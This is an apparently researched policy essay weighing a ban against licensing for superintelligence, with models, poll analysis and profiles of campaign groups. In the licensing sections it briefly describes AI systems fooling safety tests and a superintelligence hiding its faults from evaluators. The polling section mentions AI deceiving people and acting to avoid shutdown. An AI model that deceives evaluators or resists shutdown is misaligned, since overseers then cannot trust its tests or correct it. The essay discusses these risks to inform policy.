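A license protects people only if officials can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to make advanced AI share human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". In *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it*, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that no set of tests can show that an AI will not "go rogue", and that developers can design a system to fool any particular test. To people who would rather have compulsory tests than a halt, he replies that the tests are presumably meant to stop any system that fails, so requiring them may also mean stopping if nobody is confident that systems will pass. This is a good argument about superintelligence but a weaker one about today's models, some of which might pass.

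Licensing can also put officials under pressure to approve a model. Suppose Larkfield spends $1 billion training its successor model and then asks to release it. By then the company has investors to repay and customers waiting, and a refusal would waste the money. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute warns that a finished system creates enormous pressure to use it, and a temptation to leak or steal it. Requiring approval before training would reduce this pressure, but officials would then have to judge a model that does not yet exist.

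Supporters of a ban also say that a clear line is easier to defend. Krueger argues that a treaty between the United States and China could fail at any point that calls for judgement. The two countries might disagree about what "safe" means, and each would prefer tests that suited its own models. A commenter on Krueger's essay added that banning nuclear and chemical weapons has been far easier than limiting how many a country may have. The record is more mixed. The United States and Russia both met a treaty limit of 6,000 nuclear warheads in 2001, while Syria used sarin in 2017, four years after joining the ban on chemical weapons. The argument also works only if the line is clear, and the definitions in the American bill are not.

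Krueger would prefer to dismantle the supply chain for AI chips, so that a country that broke the treaty would need years to rebuild the supply chain. Krueger accepts that regulation might preserve more of AI's benefits, but thinks this is irrelevant if regulation cannot work. *Treaties, regulations, and research can be complements* replies that treaties and regulation complement each other, because they deal with different problems and need many of the same skills. For example, inspectors who learned to count chips for a licensing agency could later count them for a treaty.

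### The case for licensing

The main advantage of licensing over prohibition is that it lets safe systems go ahead. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that rules allowing AGI once it meets safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, though precise standards could be hard to write.

Licensing would also give officials experience. In the debate that Shapira published, Dean Ball said that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for specific facts about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of the metal in a turbine, rather than for proof that the plane won't crash. Ball meant this as an objection, because nobody knows which facts would show that a very general AI system is safe. But an agency might still be able to start as aviation regulators do, with narrow claims it knows how to check. According to openparliament.ca, Max Tegmark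 recommended to a Canadian parliamentary committee that lawmakers similarly start with child safety, which is already popular, and later add standards on biological weapons and on systems that could overthrow a government.

A licensing agency can change its tests faster than a legislature can amend a ban. This helps if the danger changes, but it also makes it easier for a government friendly to the industry to relax them.

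The remaining argument for licensing is that it would drive less work underground than a ban. A laboratory that expects approval has a reason to cooperate with inspectors, while under a ban it can only give up, move or hide. Bostrom warns that a pause could shift work to less scrupulous developers, or into the military if the rules exempt national security. If chips and training methods kept improving during a pause, AI might also advance dangerously fast once it ended. Krueger's reasoning suggests that licensing could instead allow more secret work, because it leaves chips and factories in place and a secret project is easier to hide among thousands of legal ones. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be larger.

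### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how much depends on that question. Suppose a government must choose a rule for one proposed superintelligence:

- *q* is the chance that the system is unsafe, and *L* is the loss if someone builds it and it is unsafe.
- *f* is the chance that a regulator approves an unsafe system.
- *e* is the chance that someone builds the system illegally under a ban, and *e′* is the same chance under licensing.
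- *B* is the benefit that a ban forgoes.

The expected loss under a ban is *e·q·L* + *B*, where the first term covers violations of the ban and *B* is the benefit everyone else loses. Under licensing, the expected loss is (*f* + *e′*)·*q·L*, where *f* accounts for unsafe systems approved by mistake and *e′* for those built illegally. A ban is therefore better when (*f* + *e′* − *e*)·*q·L* is greater than *B*.

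Let *q* be 0.1, close to the 10% chance of extinction from AI that Scher and colleagues say many experts accept. If *f* is 0.2, *e′* is 0.05 and *e* is 0.1, the ban is better when *B* is below 1.5% of *L*. If *e* is 0.3 instead, the ban is never better, because the extra illegal projects do more harm than the regulator's mistakes. The table shows the largest benefit, as a share of *L*, that a ban could give up and still be the better choice, with *q* and *e′* unchanged.

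| Chance that the regulator approves an unsafe system (*f*) | *e* = 0.05 | *e* = 0.1 | *e* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | Never better | Never better |
| 0.2 | 2% | 1.5% | Never better |
| 0.5 | 5% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

If the loss is human extinction, even a very large benefit may be small compared with *L*. The choice then depends mostly on whether *f* + *e′* is greater than *e*, so people who agree about the danger can still disagree about a ban. If Krueger is right that licensing makes secret projects easier, *e′* may be higher than *e*, and the ban would then do better than in any of these examples.

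The model covers only one decision, but a regulator would face many. If five developers each applied to build an unsafe system, and the regulator had an independent 20% chance of approving each one, the chance of at least one approval would be 67%. People could also try to build illegal systems more than once. The model assumes that an illegal system is no more dangerous than a licensed one, although people working in secret would probably take less care. It also leaves out what regulators learn over time, foreign developers whom neither rule would bind, and the harm a government might do with its new powers.

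The numbers are also invented. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating such risks. An insurer can study past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes and no precise theory for calculating their likelihood. Forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. If *q* were 0.001, the ban in the first example would be better only if it gave up less than 0.015% of *L*.

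### Caps, tiers and liability

Aguirre's scheme combines a ban with licensing. It forbids any model whose training takes more than 10^27 FLOP, and any system that runs at more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. It limits speed because a system that thinks much faster than people would be hard to supervise. Large clusters of chips would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep working.

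Below those caps, the rules depend on how many of three properties a system has. Autonomy means carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Generality means handling many kinds of task, including ones the system was not trained for. Intelligence means matching human experts at what the system does best. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general. AlphaFold has only intelligence, and Aguirre classes GPT-4 as having only generality.

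| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on the risk and use; may need an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing that the risk stays within set limits, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
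| Above either compute cap | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Larkfield's successor model, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would use half the training allowance. If it could run agents that work alone for days, it would probably be strong in all three properties, so Larkfield would need approval before training it. MIRI's plan would forbid the model.

Aguirre set the training cap above the compute used to train any model that existed in March 2025. Like any compute limit, the cap would weaken as training methods improved, so the scheme would let an international agency lower it. If a small model is trained on a larger model's answers, the scheme counts the training compute of both toward the small model's total, which closes one loophole.

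The agency could also turn part of the ban into a license by raising the caps if developers could guarantee safety, ideally with a mathematical proof. The illustrative model suggests that less than a guarantee could be enough. With *q*, *e* and *e′* as in the first example and *B* at 0.5% of *L*, licensing becomes better once *f* falls below 0.1. A government could estimate *f* by having one team hide dangerous faults in 30 weaker models while another team decides which models to approve. If the second team approved none of them, the government could be 95% confident that *f* was below about 0.1 for faults of that kind, although a superintelligence might hide its faults far better than the first team did.

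Aguirre would also make developers of systems that are strong in all three properties liable for any harm the systems cause, even if the developers were not careless. Everyone responsible for such a system could have to pay, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers could avoid this rule by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Lawmakers could introduce liability before agreeing on detailed standards, which is useful because detailed rules can take years to pass. The EU took about three and a half years to turn its AI proposal into law.

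No company could pay the damages for the worst disasters. Ball gave the example of a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, where liability would bankrupt OpenAI without fully compensating the victims. Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everyone were dead. Aguirre accepts that liability cannot replace regulation for risks on this scale.

Other plans would delay superintelligence without forbidding it permanently. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose researchers include Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed in July 2026 to put it off until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan would slow research, require more openness from laboratories and spread power among more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox describe a "Plan A" in which the United States and China would each regulate their own companies and check on the other. They think this is feasible because about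 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that governments could declare. A fixed date like 2040 lets companies plan, but researchers might not have solved the safety problem by then.

### Resilience instead of control

Narayanan and Kapoor reject both prohibition and licensing as the main defence. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. For cyberattacks, this means finding and repairing security holes in hospitals and power grids. For biological weapons, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help protect against attacks regardless of who the attacker is or which model they use.

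Narayanan and Kapoor group licensing with other attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Criminals can ignore a license, the knowledge needed to train models is already widespread, and training gets cheaper every year. If only a few companies could build models, thousands of products built on them would share the same weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

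*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that restricting access to advanced models might gain only a few months before others catch up. It also points out that free programs have for years been better than people at finding many software flaws, and that defenders made good use of them. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software in case criminals used it, but later backed down, and encryption made online banking possible.

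Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have invested far too little in resilience, which is the weak point of their plan. Building resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and legislators to provide money, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. They also concede that earlier changes were painful. For example, teenagers were able to take down major websites.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks may be too cheap to launch and too hard to stop, and suggest biological weapons as an example. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might have the advantage for a time. A single new technology that nobody could defend against might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

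Narayanan and Kapoor's point about a few months' delay is a strong objection to a rule that only restricts access to a finished model. It is a weaker objection to a worldwide halt, because followers would have no new American models to copy. They also acknowledge that if AI were heading for superintelligence, limiting who has it would be an appealing and "possibly even a necessary" step. Their disagreement with MIRI is therefore largely about what AI will become, and evidence that offices adopt AI products slowly does not show what a system could do in a laboratory.

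Governments can pursue both resilience and control, for example by screening DNA orders and forbidding the largest training runs. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but argues that their policies may be right, because a country must not slow its defences while its enemies improve their attacks. The two approaches conflict mainly over open models, which help defenders and competitors but cannot be recalled. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that promoting open models could make a superintelligence harder to control.

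### The cost of delay

Bostrom objects to a long ban because people would die while it lasts. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.

The simplest version of the argument compares life expectancies. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect roughly 1,400 more years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once and otherwise makes this possible, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, that limit falls to 33%.

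Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while researchers make the system safer. Suppose they reduce the risk by 10% of its current level each year. Waiting another year makes sense only if the safety gained is worth more than the lives lost in that year. By Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That means waiting a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%, about eight months if it starts at 20%, and not at all if it starts at 10%.

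More detailed versions account for people who are averse to risking their lives or care less about the distant future. In many of these versions, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the actual system. That strategy would rule out a decades-long ban like MIRI's, but could fit a license that let a company build a system but required it to wait before release.

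The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of *B* in the illustrative model. If *L* is the death of everyone alive, 1.5% of it is about 120 million deaths, or two years' worth at the present rate. If superintelligence could prevent all deaths as soon as it arrived, a ban in the first example would lose more lives than it saved if it lasted longer than about two years. The real limit would be longer, because new medicines take much more than two years to reach everyone.

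Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive now. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and that Bostrom's earlier work emphasised their importance. Including them would make *L* vastly larger and could justify a much longer delay. Bostrom left that analysis for later. He advised readers not to fixate on the numbers when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online.

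Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Unlike a patient who chooses to have surgery, a company that launched a superintelligence would be choosing for everyone.

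Even if superintelligence raised average life expectancy, that would not be enough to justify the risk. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the share of humanity that superintelligence kills. Under the simple model, it would then be worth killing 96% of people with certainty so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years, and few people would accept that trade.

How much people would lose under a ban also depends on how much they could achieve without superintelligence. Aguirre argues that controllable AI tools could provide almost all the benefits people want, including medical ones. In Bostrom's analysis, if people expected treatments to slow ageing by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive to benefit. A government that bans superintelligence therefore has a strong reason to fund medical AI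 and exempt it from the ban.

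## What does the public want?

The October 2025 statement would ban superintelligence until it had "strong public buy-in", so the length of the ban could depend on public opinion. Most of the relevant polls are American. Large majorities in these polls favor tighter control of AI, but support for a ban falls sharply when people can choose strict rules instead.

### The Future of Life Institute's survey

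The institute, which organised the statement, commissioned the firm Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 American adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks. Respondents also read that many researchers thought AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks.

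Sixty-four percent of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, this figure combines the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it with the 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16% were content for companies to develop it, and Bryson Gillette classed a further 16% as ambiguous.

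The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) puts support for the status quo at 5%, counting only people who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Adding those who chose development through normal business processes, which is roughly what happens now, brings the total to 16%. That is the fairer figure, though still a small minority.

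Respondents also rated several policies one at a time. Slow, heavily regulated development got 73% support, and an immediate pause until developers proved safety got 64%. Some respondents supported policies that contradict each other. Among those who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation was their most popular option.

### Independent polls from 2026

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on September 30, offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Twelve days earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

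Support for regulation in general is much higher. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2 and found that 75% wanted more regulation of AI, including 48% who wanted much more, while 4% wanted less. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 people, of whom 68% thought there was too little regulation and 8% too much.

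*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. (This Sanders is a reporter, not the senator.) In the poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Someone who answered "too fast" might want a ban, a license or just more careful companies, so the 64% figure doesn't measure support for any particular policy.

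Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% a month earlier, and 11% thought the effect was positive (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

### When people can choose strict rules instead

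The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of advanced AI, ran the clearest test of a middle option. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels on June 10 and 11, 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The ban in the survey covered systems more powerful than today's and would last until research proved them safe (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. But when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, including guardrails against bioweapons and loss of human control, 66% chose the standards and only 21% chose the ban. Most of the ban's supporters in the first question apparently chose it because they opposed having no rules.

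The same voters also agreed, by 82% to 8%, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This is weaker evidence of support for the October 2025 statement than the margin suggests, because it is easy to agree with a sensible-sounding sentence that mentions no drawbacks or alternatives. Voters could also reject the temporary ban on models more powerful than today's and still want a ban on superintelligence without contradicting themselves, since a more powerful model need not be smarter than humans.

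The differences between these questions matter more than the differences between pollsters:

| Policy | Alternative offered | Support | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never develop superhuman AI | Several other answers, including waiting until it is safe | 30% | Bryson Gillette, 2025 |
| Ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
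| The same ban | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| Immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | None | 64% | Bryson Gillette, 2025 |
| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Three other answers, including slowing down | 30% | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 |
| Required government review of the most capable models | Voluntary review | 65% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
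| Formal review, like that for new drugs | A light touch | 68% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| More regulation | The same or less | 75% | YouGov, spring 2026 |

None of these pollsters asked people to choose between government review and a ban. About two thirds of voters preferred review, but only over weaker options. Officials could also have the power to review a model without the power to refuse its release, and voters may not have noticed the difference. The comparison with new drugs suggests a veto more clearly, and slightly more people supported that version. These questions were about release, so they provide little evidence of support for requiring a license to train a model.

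### Polls on the September 2026 bills

In a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by the progressive group Data for Progress, 68% supported Sanders and Casar's plan, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). The group published the result about two weeks before the sponsors released the bill's text, so respondents could not have known that the bill would forbid any system able to hack or to automate AI research, which probably includes today's leading models. The poll is good evidence that the idea appeals to voters, but not that they would accept losing tools they already use.

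In Britain, YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, the group that later drafted Sobel's bill. Of those surveyed, 60% supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. As in the United States, requiring proof of safety was more popular than a ban. The poll came 20 months before the bill, so respondents were not judging its life sentences or its limits on improving a model's skills.

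### Other countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey about military AI, suggests that people in Britain judge AI by how it is used. On a seven-point scale, British respondents rated using AI to find supply routes in satellite images at 5.1 on average, but rated a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention at only 3.9. Their average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.1. These answers are at least as consistent with support for rules on particular uses as with support for a ban on a class of model.

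The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study, and 70% thought AI needed regulation. But enthusiasm for AI varies widely between countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Online surveys in China reach mostly urban, educated people, so the real gap may be smaller. Even so, a worldwide vote on superintelligence might have a very different result from an American one.

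### China, cures and the choice of words

The available polls don't support the expectation, common among opponents of a ban, that hearing about China will change voters' minds. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half felt the same about competing with China. Neither pollster asked whether the United States should stop if China refuses to.

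In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% of respondents considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 58% considered an end to disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Yet most still opposed developing either under current conditions. Everyone was shown the same lists of benefits and risks, so the results can't be used to measure how much either list changed people's answers. To measure that, a pollster would have to show the lists to randomly chosen groups.

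Public support for a ban depends moderately on how the technology is defined. Only 17% of respondents thought nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, compared with 30% for superhuman AI. Expert-level AI would perform as well as skilled humans across a wide range of tasks. A law that banned AGI as well as superintelligence would therefore start with less support than one that banned only superintelligence.

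Small changes in wording can greatly change how many people say they are concerned about AI. In spring 2026, YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 45% were very or somewhat concerned. In September, Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and 73% were concerned. Some of the increase may be real, because the Hugging Face break-in became public between the two polls. But Quinnipiac also asked about something much milder, a potential threat rather than the end of the human race.

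The order of questions can also affect the answers. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll published by the campaign group Demand Progress, asked whether people could use AI to develop weapons or blackmail users, and then whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. People who had just thought about blackmail and nuclear weapons were more likely to agree.

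### Party, age and experience with AI

Party differences are small on some questions and large on others. The AI Policy Institute found that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats but only 58% of Republicans wanted more regulation than there is. Wording may explain the difference, since the institute's question described specific guardrails and many Republicans may dislike the word "regulation" itself. The Republican figure in the Annenberg survey was up from 53% four months earlier.

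The evidence on age is mixed. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of voters over 65 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. But in the Annenberg survey, people under 30 were the most likely to think there was too little regulation, at 74%. Gallup also found that attitudes had cooled most among young adults. Younger people may enjoy AI more and still distrust the companies that make it.

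People who use AI heavily are somewhat less supportive of restrictions. Annenberg found that 63% of heavy users thought there was too little regulation, compared with 71% of non-users. Knowledge seems to have the opposite effect. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current AI can do, and 72% of the high scorers opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of the low scorers. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so the result may show only that people who have heard about AI's dangers worry about them.

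### Does support survive more information?

Pollsters have tested public opinion on these proposals less than the number of polls might suggest. In 2023, YouGov found 58% to 61% support for a pause on AI research, depending on the wording, while another survey with more neutral wording found about 51%. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports clear support for slowing AI across more and less detailed versions of the question.

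*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the opinions of 89 people before and after an event at Harvard. The share who strongly agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. But 93% had agreed at least somewhat before the event, so the audience was not typical of the public, and the study had no comparison group.

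The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, briefs respondents before it asks for their views. In its August 2025 questionnaire, it described AI's positive results before the concerns, and told respondents that some of the concerns were "long term or hypothetical". In a 2024 survey by the same group, about eight in ten favoured requiring AI programs that make important decisions to pass a test before use. This suggests that people still support prior testing after a briefing, though reading arguments alone differs from questioning experts and debating with other people. Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen citizens in 2024 to discuss AI's place in society generally, but they did not consider whether to ban superintelligence.

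Some answers also suggest that people have not settled on a view. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll quoted in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 66% thought AI development needed to slow down, while 76% thought people needed to keep up with it. In an online survey of 6,594 people the same month by Blue Rose Research (2026), 57% thought AI was moving too fast, but slightly more were optimistic about its future (44%) than pessimistic (41%). These views are compatible, but someone who holds all of them might be open to persuasion by either side.

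### Do voters care enough to change their vote?

People who support a ban in a poll may still vote on other issues, such as food prices. Polls that ask only about AI cannot show how it ranks among other issues, and there is little evidence on that ranking. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this does not show that they would vote on it themselves. The centrist think tank Third Way and the polling firm GBAO surveyed 1,000 registered voters in July 2026. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker 2026) reported that voters worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. Superintelligence is a more distant worry than losing a job or having a child who uses a chatbot.

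The November 2026 midterm elections did not settle what the public wants. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but Ortutay and Sanders had reported in October that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. The leading Democrats also did not campaign together for a ban. When Axios asked likely presidential candidates in August about Bernie Sanders's call for a pause, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff declined to comment on halting the technology, and Ro Khanna talked about pausing data center construction in three states (Axios, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Six weeks before the election, Bernie Sanders was still urging candidates to "start talking about it now" (Wu, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, 2026).

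Data centers were an issue in major election races, but voters who oppose one may be worried about electricity bills or noise rather than AI. Polling on data centers also shows the same preference for rules over bans. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% of respondents would ban a local data center if the alternative was one with no AI rules, but only 38% would if the alternative came with guardrails.

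### Would the public ever give its consent?

The polls show that superintelligence does not have strong public buy-in in the United States today. It is harder to tell whether the public would support it later. The statement's buy-in condition would matter most after scientists had agreed that superintelligence was safe, but pollsters have mostly asked about the present.

In the Bryson Gillette survey, 34% wanted to wait for confirmation of safety and 16% were already content, so support would reach roughly 50% if everyone in the first group accepted development once safety was confirmed. The 30% who answered "never" would presumably still object, and the rest were ambiguous or unsure. That level of support might win a referendum, but with nearly a third firmly against, few people would call it strong buy-in. Many of the 34% might also not believe the scientists, since only 24% of Americans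 in the September Quinnipiac poll had even some trust in the leaders of the companies that would supply much of the evidence.

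## Who campaigns for and against a ban?

Many Americans tell pollsters they want limits on AI, and a few small nonprofits are trying to turn that support into a ban on superintelligence. AI companies and their investors have more money and mostly want milder rules. Two political networks spent heavily on AI in the 2026 midterm elections, and neither campaigned for a ban, although one wants stricter regulation.

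### The groups that want a ban

The Future of Life Institute is unusually rich for a campaign group. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency then worth more than $600 million. The institute looks for allies who agree on little besides AI. Nguyen reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that about 90 political and community leaders met at a New Orleans hotel in early January 2026 for a secret conference on AI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* followed in March, and its endorsers include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

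On September 15 the institute held an all-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), the aim was to convince Congress to act faster. Nine days later, Anthony Aguirre welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations for a slower race but wanted "practical solutions" (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

MIRI supplies much of the theory and the most detailed draft treaty. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, made the case for a ban to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Late that year MIRI began its first fundraiser in six years, aiming to raise $6 million.

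PauseAI, which relies on volunteers, began in the Netherlands in 2023 and wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems. In April 2026 its American branch, PauseAI US, planned four days of lobbying lessons and meetings with congressional offices. The invitation, *PauseCon US*, listed the aims as preventing AI from destroying the world, learning how to make political change and having fun.

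### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI asks lawmakers for a meeting, usually without an introduction, and keeps asking if they don't reply. At the meeting, its staff spend about 45 minutes explaining why superintelligence might cause human extinction, then ask the lawmaker to support a short public statement.

Parliamentary staff initially warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The group kept the word, and in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) reported support from one in three lawmakers. The rate later rose to about one in two. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that the first ten supporters were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, they began introducing their colleagues. These rates cover only lawmakers who agreed to a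 meeting, who are probably more open to the message than those who ignored the emails, so they don't show how persuasive the briefing would be to Parliament as a whole.

By May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters, 93 of them in the two Houses at Westminster (about one member in fifteen) and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The statement says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, but not for a ban. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, said that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI as well as recognition of the threat (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

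lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, compares the campaign with eight others and rates it among the fastest and cheapest. The article declares a conflict of interest, since its writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI. On its figures, about three staff won 125 supporters in 16 months, or eight a month. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law won 412 MPs in three and a half years, or ten a month, but had at least 120 staff and a much more familiar cause. It also got its law.

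ControlAI has not won a ban, though it has come further than most groups of its size. Its work led to two debates in the House of Lords, the "kill switch" amendment and Sobel's bill. In Canada, one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year and helped bring about parliamentary hearings. But signing a statement takes little effort, and most of the British lawmakers who signed ControlAI's had probably not spoken out. When about 120 had signed, ControlAI had counted 21 occasions on which British lawmakers it had briefed spoke or wrote publicly about extinction from AI or preventing superintelligence.

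ControlAI now wants much more money. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour put the chance of an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million. They admit that these numbers are mostly gut feeling. They are optimistic because they think almost nobody wants to die, so a campaign against extinction needn't outspend its opponents. That would be true if people agreed about the risk, but many of ControlAI's opponents think that superintelligence is far off or that developers can make it safe, and they have money to promote those views.

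### Employees of AI companies

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools could help enforce a ban, but someone who wants to build superintelligence slowly could also sign the letter and oppose the Sanders–Casar bill.

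Far fewer employees have publicly endorsed that bill. Cappelletti named two, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, from a larger group whose size the story did not give. Endorsing a bill that might dissolve one's employer takes more courage than asking for better tools, so the gap is an imprecise measure of opinion inside the laboratories. Some critics speak up after leaving. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, agreed to join Sanders and Bannon at the September assembly, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*.

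### Industry money in elections

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as they do not coordinate their spending with candidates. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors. The network copied the cryptocurrency industry, which had built a huge fund to reward friendly candidates of both parties and punish hostile ones. It also has a nonprofit arm that does not have to name its donors, as Citation Needed notes.

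Its advertisements do not always mention AI regulation, the issue it campaigns on. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that called a Republican candidate a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned artificial intelligence.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced $20 million for a related nonprofit, Public First Action, and Dario Amodei has personally given the network $1 million. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gives to the nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. By June the groups favouring safety rules had outspent their opponents by nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to figures that Fortune (2026) took from the news site Transformer.

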